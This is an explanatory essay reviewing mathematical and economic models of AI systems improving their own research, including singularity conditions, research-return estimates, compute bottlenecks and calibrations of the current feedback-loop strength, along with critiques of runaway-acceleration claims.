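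His model has one equation for the size of the research community, *c*, and one for computing power per dollar, *x*. The community grows at the rate R·x, where *R* is annual spending on AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of *x* is proportional to *c*. Combining them gives:

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The constant *a* is about 0.173, which gives the four-year doubling when *c* stays at its starting value of 1. Once *c* is large, the c² term dominates and the model behaves like the power law with *r* = 2.

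Solomonoff calculated that the community would become infinite after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community. The time rises to 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years at a hundredth, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long.

He didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

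Ord gives a simpler version of the model that shows how long each generation takes. In it, AI researchers run on computers, and each time computing speed doubles, they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the series is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to four years. The eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours and the twenty-first about one minute, including the time to build any new chip factories.

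Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double each time. If machines of generation *n* are n² times as fast as the first, the generation times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the machines are only *n* times as fast, the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and there is no singularity.

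The same reasoning applies to AI that makes its successors quicker to train, but in practice engineers could not keep cutting training time forever.

### What ends the acceleration

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. A singular curve could still describe a real process well for a while, just as an exponential describes bacterial growth until the food runs out. The question is what stops the acceleration, and at what level.

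Capability may have a ceiling. The standard equation for exponential growth with a ceiling is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where *A* is capability and *K* is the ceiling. If *K* is a million, the extra term slows growth by only 0.1 per cent at a capability of 1,000. When *A* reaches *K*, the terms cancel and growth stops. Early measurements therefore give almost no indication of where the ceiling is. Similar terms can add a ceiling to equations for super-exponential growth.

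Several different limits could set the ceiling, and they could be far apart. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, and could not predict every chaotic system. Silicon chips may stop improving well before computing reaches its physical limits. Neural networks may fall short of the best possible algorithms, or there may be too little training data for some skills. An explosion could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the system that started it. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion must end in a perfectly rational or all-knowing AI, or that all explosions would end at the same level.

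The other limit is a minimum generation time, which Ord considers particularly likely. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. But an AI system could rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, in seconds.

These short loops are a possible objection to his argument. If the floor were a few seconds, capability might pass every level that matters before the floor made any difference. Ord answers that rewriting a scaffold improves only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the gains would soon run out unless the underlying model also improved. That seems plausible for current systems, but it is an engineering judgement that the theorem doesn't settle.

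Suppose each generation raises capability by half, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The generation times add up to 120 months, so capability would become infinite after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, the process reaches that floor after 24 generations, or about 9.2 years, with capability roughly 17,000 times its starting level. The floor has no effect until then. Afterwards, capability grows exponentially, by a factor of about 130 a year, reaching about 650,000 times its starting level at ten years.

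If each generation brings a fixed percentage gain, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might pass through these phases:

- Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at roughly a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
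- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The result depends on the size of the gains. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth at the floor would be linear.

None of this makes recursive self-improvement safe. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only sped up research tenfold and left the shape of the curve unchanged. Each year would then bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. If the original curve was exponential, the new one would be too, so a test for super-exponential growth would not detect the speedup.

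### The choice of measure

The equations treat capability as a number, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists the choice of a growing quantity as the first component of any singularity hypothesis, before the claim that growth accelerates.

Whether a chess program's improvement is linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. Chess strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, which is essentially the logarithm of a more basic quantity that gives the odds of one player beating another. A program whose Elo rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

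Whether capability grows faster than exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If capability A increases at a rate of A·log(A), it grows doubly exponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially.

Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. For example, 1/(1 − t) and its natural logarithm both become infinite at t = 1, although at t = 0.99 the first has reached 100 and the second only 4.6. Ord shows that any two measures will have the same singularities if neither can rise without limit unless the other does too.

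Other pairs of measures lack this property. Suppose a machine fails once every 100 hours, then once every 1,000, and eventually never. Its average time between failures has gone to infinity, but its reliability has only reached 100 per cent. Ord borrows the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that exists only because of how the system is measured.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a model succeeded at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It would not mean infinite intelligence, because the model might still be poor at learning from few examples, continuing to learn after training or producing original ideas. Another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power, or solve harder ones.

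There is also little reason to expect an infinite time horizon to cause an explosion. The horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, but generation times fall only if the model works faster. Computational efficiency affects research speed more directly. But Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make current AI good at work whose quality can't be checked automatically by a computer.

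### What measurements can establish

If capability followed the power law, *r* would be the same at every level, so one accurate measurement of it would be enough to tell whether growth leads to a singularity. Ord shows that without an assumption about the formula, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a future singularity.

Suppose the speed of improvement is *A*² until capability reaches 1,000, and proportional to *A* from then on. Every measurement below 1,000 gives an *r* of 2, yet capability never becomes infinite. Now suppose the speed is the square root of *A* up to 1,000 and rises as *A*² beyond it. The early measurements give an *r* of 1/2, which looks safe, but capability later becomes infinite in a finite time. The outcome depends on an integral over capability levels up to infinity, so the levels nobody has observed can always reverse it.

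Rising growth rates also don't prove that capability would become infinite at a finite date. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite at every date.

Ord's other negative result is that small errors in *r* matter greatly near the threshold. In the first table of this section, an *r* of 0.9 produces a thousandfold rise in ten years, while an *r* of 1.1 produces an infinite one. Measurements of AI capability are too rough to separate such values reliably. Ord still counts an estimate above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether the estimate is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. This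 gives regulators a reason to ask laboratories to report generation times.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are much more confident. They claim that operators can use records of power, bandwidth, data and benchmark scores to certify that no singularity will occur, or to identify a real risk of one. Their central test is an estimate of *r*. If the estimate stays above 1 and no physical limit intervenes, they calculate the latest date by which a singularity would occur. If it stays at or below 1 and improvement stays within the limits they derive, they rule out a singularity.

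The computing facility's electricity supply, cooling, memory and data links physically limit how many bits it can process each second. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Jafari and colleagues use these limits to derive a maximum rate of improvement.

That maximum is the facility's processing limit multiplied by a function of the system's current capability. If more capable systems get disproportionately more improvement out of each bit, the function can rise so steeply that the equations produce a singularity even with a fixed electricity supply. Capping the power rules out a singularity only if the function doesn't rise too steeply at any capability level, including levels no system has reached. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the function from past data, so the guarantee depends on the kind of extrapolation that Ord shows is unreliable.

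Their model also shrinks the interval between updates to zero, which leaves out generation time. With a fixed interval, an *r* above 1 would not produce a singularity.

The capability score is a further problem because it has a finite maximum and so can't go to infinity. It rises as errors on a set of benchmarks fall towards a minimum that no system can beat. Moving the zero point of the scale also affects the test, although Jafari and colleagues state that it does not. For a quantity that grows exponentially from 1, the estimate should be exactly 1. Adding 1 to every score raises the estimate at the start to 2. The estimate then falls towards 1 but stays above it at every finite date, so a precise enough test would detect runaway feedback in an ordinary exponential.

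Noisy data can cause the opposite error. In one version of the test, an operator assumes that *r* is no greater than 1 unless the data clearly contradict this. If they don't, and improvement has stayed within the physical limits, the operator may certify that there will be no singularity. Poor measurements are less likely to contradict the assumption, so a laboratory with bad data would get the certificate more easily. Jafari and colleagues also give a stricter rule, which requires the top of the estimate's confidence range to be no higher than 1. That removes the advantage of bad data, but the estimate still covers only capability levels that the laboratory has already reached.

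## Economic models of AI that improves AI software

Economists who model AI research usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth driven by human inventors. Ord restates it as:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each one is. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort and the time large groups spend coordinating. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast.

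Beta (β), which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by about a quarter.

With a fixed research staff, growth always slows. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

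AI offers a shorter route. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the compute devoted to it, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI software turns compute into work. Let *A* now stand for that efficiency. Then L = C·A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute is constant, this is the power law from the previous section with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, because the extra AI labour then outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table shows one case with β below λ and one with β above it, both with a λ of 0.6.

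| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| When efficiency doubles, extra labour multiplies the growth rate by | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Harder ideas multiply it by | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Both together multiply it by | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| First doubling of efficiency takes | 12 months | 12 months |
| Sixth doubling takes | 6 months | 24 months |

Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, because the equation doesn't include any increase in the AI's intelligence. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many copies of a researcher whose ability hasn't changed. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably involves improving both efficiency and intelligence. He adds that an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled.

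I think "lower bound" is right only if the rest of the equation holds. The equation has no term for experiments, and it assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Either simplification could make the real process slower than the model.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues add the missing inputs by modeling AI development as a network. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce, and the arrow's strength is an elasticity.

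Their baseline model has two loops that start from algorithmic efficiency and lead back to new algorithmic discoveries. The direct loop represents the effect of existing algorithms on how hard the next discovery is. The core loop runs through AI's capability. Strengths multiply along a loop, as the first section explained, and adding the loops together gives the total elasticity:

Total = (algorithms → discoveries) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → discoveries)

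The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a total of 1, at which growth is exactly exponential.

The AI version of Jones's equation is a special case. Its direct loop has strength 1 − β and its core loop has strength λ, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5 and the two arrows of the core loop have strengths of 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9, so progress slows down. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers and the second arrow strengthens from 0.8 to 1.1, the total rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.1) = 1.05 and progress starts to accelerate.

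The direct loop has been well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, so self-sustaining acceleration in AI would probably depend on the core loop.

With this approach, economists need to know only the elasticities at a given moment, not the full formula for how people, AI and chips combine to produce discoveries. But the answer applies only to that moment, because the elasticities can change as AI improves.

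### Bottlenecks

A shortage of human judgement, experiment compute or inference compute would weaken the arrow from capability to discoveries.

If AI agents can do some parts of research but not others, the parts that still need human judgement limit how much faster the research can go. Suppose coding takes 80 per cent of a project's time and choosing which experiments to run takes the other 20 per cent. If AI makes the coding instantaneous but people still choose the experiments, the project goes five times as fast, and better coding can't speed it up any further.

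Experiment compute is a bottleneck if researchers can't tell which ideas work without trying them. A laboratory with a thousand times as many proposals and the same number of chips can test only a small fraction of them. More capable AI might choose better experiments or learn the same things from smaller ones, so the severity of the bottleneck depends on how far good thinking can replace testing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from past data was inconclusive.

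If inference compute is short, a more capable model contributes little, because the company has few spare chips to run it on.

Training compute and data affect the other arrow in the core loop, from algorithms to capability. Some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it beyond 10 has no effect unless compute also increases.

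Past algorithmic progress seems to have helped large training runs more than small ones. But this may be because compute was growing quickly, which gave researchers a reason to look for algorithms that suit large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might find other kinds of algorithms.

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of training data would matter. It would matter less if most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they already have, as some estimates suggest. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues instead that most algorithmic progress consists of improvements to the data itself. Even if he is right, AI could relieve part of the shortage by helping to design the tasks that later models train on. Better filtering of existing text is probably a one-time gain.

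AI that improves only some of the algorithms may speed up growth only temporarily. If two necessary parts of training each use half of the compute, improving one of them can at most double overall efficiency, even if that part ends up needing almost no compute. Some components also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can become at most twice as efficient.

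More money could ease several of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies can already afford more chips and data as their models improve, but they expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad AI capability because the core loop needs only AI that is good at improving AI. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms, which in turn increase narrow capability. Broad capability raises economic output but, in this version of the model, does not help improve algorithms. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms therefore depends only on narrow capability.

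Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic gain reaches it and whether that share is changing. Suppose the feedback loops add up to 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency also reduces that share by 0.3 per cent, the figure for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, the growth rate of broad capability falls even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

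This could happen if AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising algorithms and much of mathematics and programming. Work that needs scarce data or slow human feedback could lag far behind. Economic statistics might then show little sign of an acceleration already well under way inside a laboratory.

The separation between narrow and broad progress may not last. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification, and they suggest that a narrow system could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning after deployment. Such a discovery could quickly make narrow progress broad, so the narrow case gives people outside the laboratory only limited reassurance.

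### How fast and how large

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of model to make an estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They focused on one ratio, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A hundred people working for two years count as twice the effort of a hundred people working for one year. Cunningham and colleagues call a similar ratio the return to research.

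In the simple AI version of Jones's model, the return to research is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1. Eth and Davidson argued that it could be, which would make a software intelligence explosion plausible. They called the ratio *r*, but it is different from the exponent *r* in the previous section, which also has a threshold of 1.

The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. It assumes that compute then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

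Unlike Ord's version, theirs accounts for experiments. Research effort is L^α·C^(1−α), where *L* is AI labour, *C* is compute for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. Their median value for α is 0.5, so a hundred times as much labour with the same compute gives ten times the research effort. With a λ of 0.6, discoveries come about four times as fast.

The condition for acceleration is now λ·α > β. At the median values, λ·α is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and β is 0.25, so software progress only just accelerates. If research didn't need experiments, the comparison would be 0.6 against 0.25.

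Their formula may still understate how much compute constrains progress. It lets extra labour increase research effort without limit, even when the number of chips is fixed. If thinking can't replace experiments beyond a certain point, a lack of compute would hold back progress much sooner.

Davidson and Houlden also add a ceiling. Each doubling of software reduces the return to research by a fixed amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. They then run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

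| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ·α | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years do. The same amounts of progress fit into four months in about 40 and 10 per cent of the runs. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

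Here, a year of AI progress means a year of combined gains from compute and software at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half to each, so three years of AI progress require six years of software progress. If software progress became eight times as fast on the first day and stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. The median case can therefore exceed three years of AI progress in one year without further acceleration.

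The feedback in the median case is weak. At first, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, compared with 24 per cent less in the scenario by Chan and colleagues. The return to research falls from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. This looks more like a large one-off jump in speed than the runaway growth of the boundary case.

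The inputs rest heavily on judgement. One source for the initial speed-up was a survey of five researchers, whose direct estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. The estimated distance to the ceiling comes partly from comparing AI training with the much smaller computation that a human brain uses in learning, and partly from guesses about how far software could improve on the brain. Davidson and Houlden call this distance a massive remaining uncertainty. The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several successive tenfold improvements.

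The estimated return to research is also sensitive to assumptions. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times, up to about 4 and then down to 1.2. One adjustment doubles the figure because better training methods also allow a company to train a more capable model. They based this factor of 2 on estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7, the final estimate would have been about 1.0, which is the threshold.

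The 60 per cent figure therefore summarises what Davidson and Houlden believe about the inputs, and they describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In the model, software progress accelerates if λ·α exceeds β. Measurements are needed to establish whether it does in a real laboratory, and whether it still would after AI had taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the feedback has so far been too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

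### Retraining from scratch

These economic models assume that AI labour grows as soon as software improves. In practice, a company often has to train a new AI model first. If research keeps speeding up and training doesn't, training will eventually take up most of the time between generations.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided it can spread the work across enough chips.

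Retraining delays the acceleration proportionally more in the most explosive scenarios. Suppose software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. If a single doubling of software were enough to double the speed of research, the company would need two doublings instead of one.

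The note also includes a spreadsheet model in which retraining makes a much larger difference than in the simple calculation. In one version, capability reaches infinity five months after full automation if improvements take effect immediately. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. The effect is larger because the spreadsheet starts with research already about ten times as fast as today, while training runs are still long. A company that automated its research gradually would probably have shortened its training runs by then.

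When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed. This is not very surprising, because most of their median result comes from the initial jump in speed, and their estimate of that jump already allowed for training time.

All these calculations let training times keep shrinking as software improves, which a minimum generation time of the kind Ord expects would eventually prevent.

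Forethought also leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as making a finished model more efficient to run, but notes that large enough improvements of this kind could allow a much faster explosion.

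## Statistical estimates of the feedback's strength

Whether a real laboratory is above or below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on parameters that economists have to estimate from data. Of these, they have studied the return to research the longest.

If a technology grows at a fairly steady rate, the return on research effort is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of that effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If research effort also triples, the return is 1. If effort quadruples, the return is about 0.8 (ln 3 / ln 4).

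Cunningham and colleagues rely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) for their claim that the direct loop, from past discoveries to new ones, is weak in traditional industries. But better seeds don't do the research that produces the next generation of seeds, so the histories of these industries can't show what happens when a technology supplies its own researchers.

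Software is a closer comparison. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) also found that past discoveries alone would not make progress accelerate. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that Erdil and colleagues thought returns might be high enough for acceleration once AI provides the research labour, though the evidence was imperfect and varied by context.

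Eth and Davidson were more optimistic about returns in their report for Forethought. They compared software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that progress had probably been faster.

The result depends on how the analyst measures effort. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the return is above the threshold of 1 when measured against a staff that doubles (1.6), but below it when measured against chips (0.9).

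The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since estimated their own model. According to Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

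The return to research does not measure whether a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could make use of a huge number of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute and the company responds by using 2 per cent more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2.

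If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits total research effort. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour |
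|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation used the second row. If the elasticity is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and a software explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this requirement fairly implausible, because if it held, even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion. A large one-off jump is still possible. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a starting weight on compute of 0.1, effort could rise tenfold before reaching its ceiling.

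Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They fitted two production functions, which are formulas for how inputs combine into research, to these data. The first uses compute and labour and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

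The two estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it were a substitute for staff. But the compute needed for frontier models grew faster than its price fell. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest models need 100 times as much of it, one experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them.

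Random error doesn't explain the disagreement. Even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the first estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the second is more than two below it. They don't claim to know which formula is right. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the formula were correct.

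Research compute is the weakest input. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would not affect either estimate if the true fraction were constant, but could distort both if it varied.

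The fixed fraction is especially awkward for the second formula because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also means that the regression uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, so some of its almost perfect fit is automatic.

Even with better records from 2014–2024, estimating what happens under automated research would require a long extrapolation. In that period compute became cheap and laboratories used more of it per person. Automated research would do the reverse, with labour suddenly abundant and chips scarce.

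### The 15 per cent threshold

Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which includes a rough calibration of the loop's present strength. That strength is the product of three numbers:

- The return to research, which they set at 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they set at 6.5. A regression of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against training compute gives this figure, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. It assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does.
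- The response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no evidence.

They therefore calculate how large the third number would have to be. One ECI point corresponds to a rise of about 15 per cent (1/6.5) in algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, that rise requires 15 per cent more research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic at least 15 per cent more productive.

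Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that compounds at about 9 per cent per point.

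The difference between 15 and 9 per cent per point compounds. Over 15 points, about a year's gain, research productivity grows by a factor of 8.1 at the higher rate and 3.6 at the lower.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff estimated their own gains, and even if people worked four times faster, total research output would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs compute. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points don't quite match.

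But 9 per cent is an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last five would have added 15 per cent.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and the table shows what each would imply if the rest of the calibration stayed the same.

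| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the 9 per cent estimate would already be above the threshold. But that row fits badly with the other inputs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so combined with tenfold algorithmic progress it should add about 25 ECI points a year. With threefold progress it should add about 17, which is much closer to the actual gain. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average, but weak evidence about how far below it is now.

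### Naam's larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated in a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15/9).

The same published inputs produce a gap of Naam's size under less generous assumptions, although his own model may differ in detail. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight in research, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. The staff estimates may also be too high, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

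| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | Weight of labour in research | Research gain per ECI point | Loop must become stronger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | all of it | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | all of it | 4.4% | 3.4 times |
| 4 times | one third | 2.9% | 5 times |
| 2 times | one third | 1.5% | 10 times |

Another estimate starts from AI labour. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the gap is again 5 to 10 times.

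The two analyses therefore differ less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop would not pass the threshold even if a very favourable report were true. The lower rows use values that are probably more realistic for a laboratory where people still direct the work. With those values, a year's gain of 15 points would raise research effort by a quarter to a half, but self-sustaining acceleration needs an eightfold rise.

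That distance shrinks as AI takes over more of the research, because the weight of AI labour grows. At the upper estimate of 30 per cent, the loop would reach the threshold once AI labour made up about half of research spending. At 15 per cent, AI labour would have to make up essentially all of it. A large gap today is therefore good evidence that no explosion is under way, but much weaker evidence about what full automation would do.

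Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, the company's models reached an 80 per cent success rate without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores that GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, should manage METR coding tasks that would take a person about four hours, or 16 times as long. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ. The comparison shows that coding benchmarks overstate how independently AI can do research, but it can't measure the strength of the feedback loop, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still save its user most of a day.

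### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* makes a broader case against a runaway loop. Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development, but expects three sources of friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

The first is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set because it gets a clear score for each attempt. But people don't always find a more accurate model more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together without ruining one ability to improve another. Lambert recalls that AutoML, an earlier wave of tools for automatically designing models, attracted immense hype during his doctorate but never changed his job.

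The second is that each extra agent adds less. The agents are copies of similar models, so they tend to propose similar things, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, the rule from computer design behind the coding example in the previous section. If 95 per cent of a job can run in parallel, ten workers make it 6.9 times as fast, but 100 make it only 17 times as fast.

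Lambert's third source is competition for resources inside a company. Managers decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, and they are unlikely to give all of it to an unsupervised system. He considers this a minor drag on progress, though it matters more to people who worry about losing control.

The best reply to Lambert is that a feedback loop can lose much of its strength to friction and still accelerate. If its strength would be 1.5 without friction, it stays above the threshold of 1 until friction removes a third of it. Past data also include much of the friction Lambert describes. Human laboratories duplicate work, argue over budgets and pursue ideas that fail, yet Eth and Davidson still estimated a return to research above 1. Lambert gives no figure for the losses, so he hasn't shown that they are large enough to bring the loop below the threshold.

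This reply isn't conclusive, because the data come from human researchers. A thousand copies of one model may duplicate each other's work far more than a thousand people with different training and hunches would, so the return to research could be lower for AI than it has been for humans.

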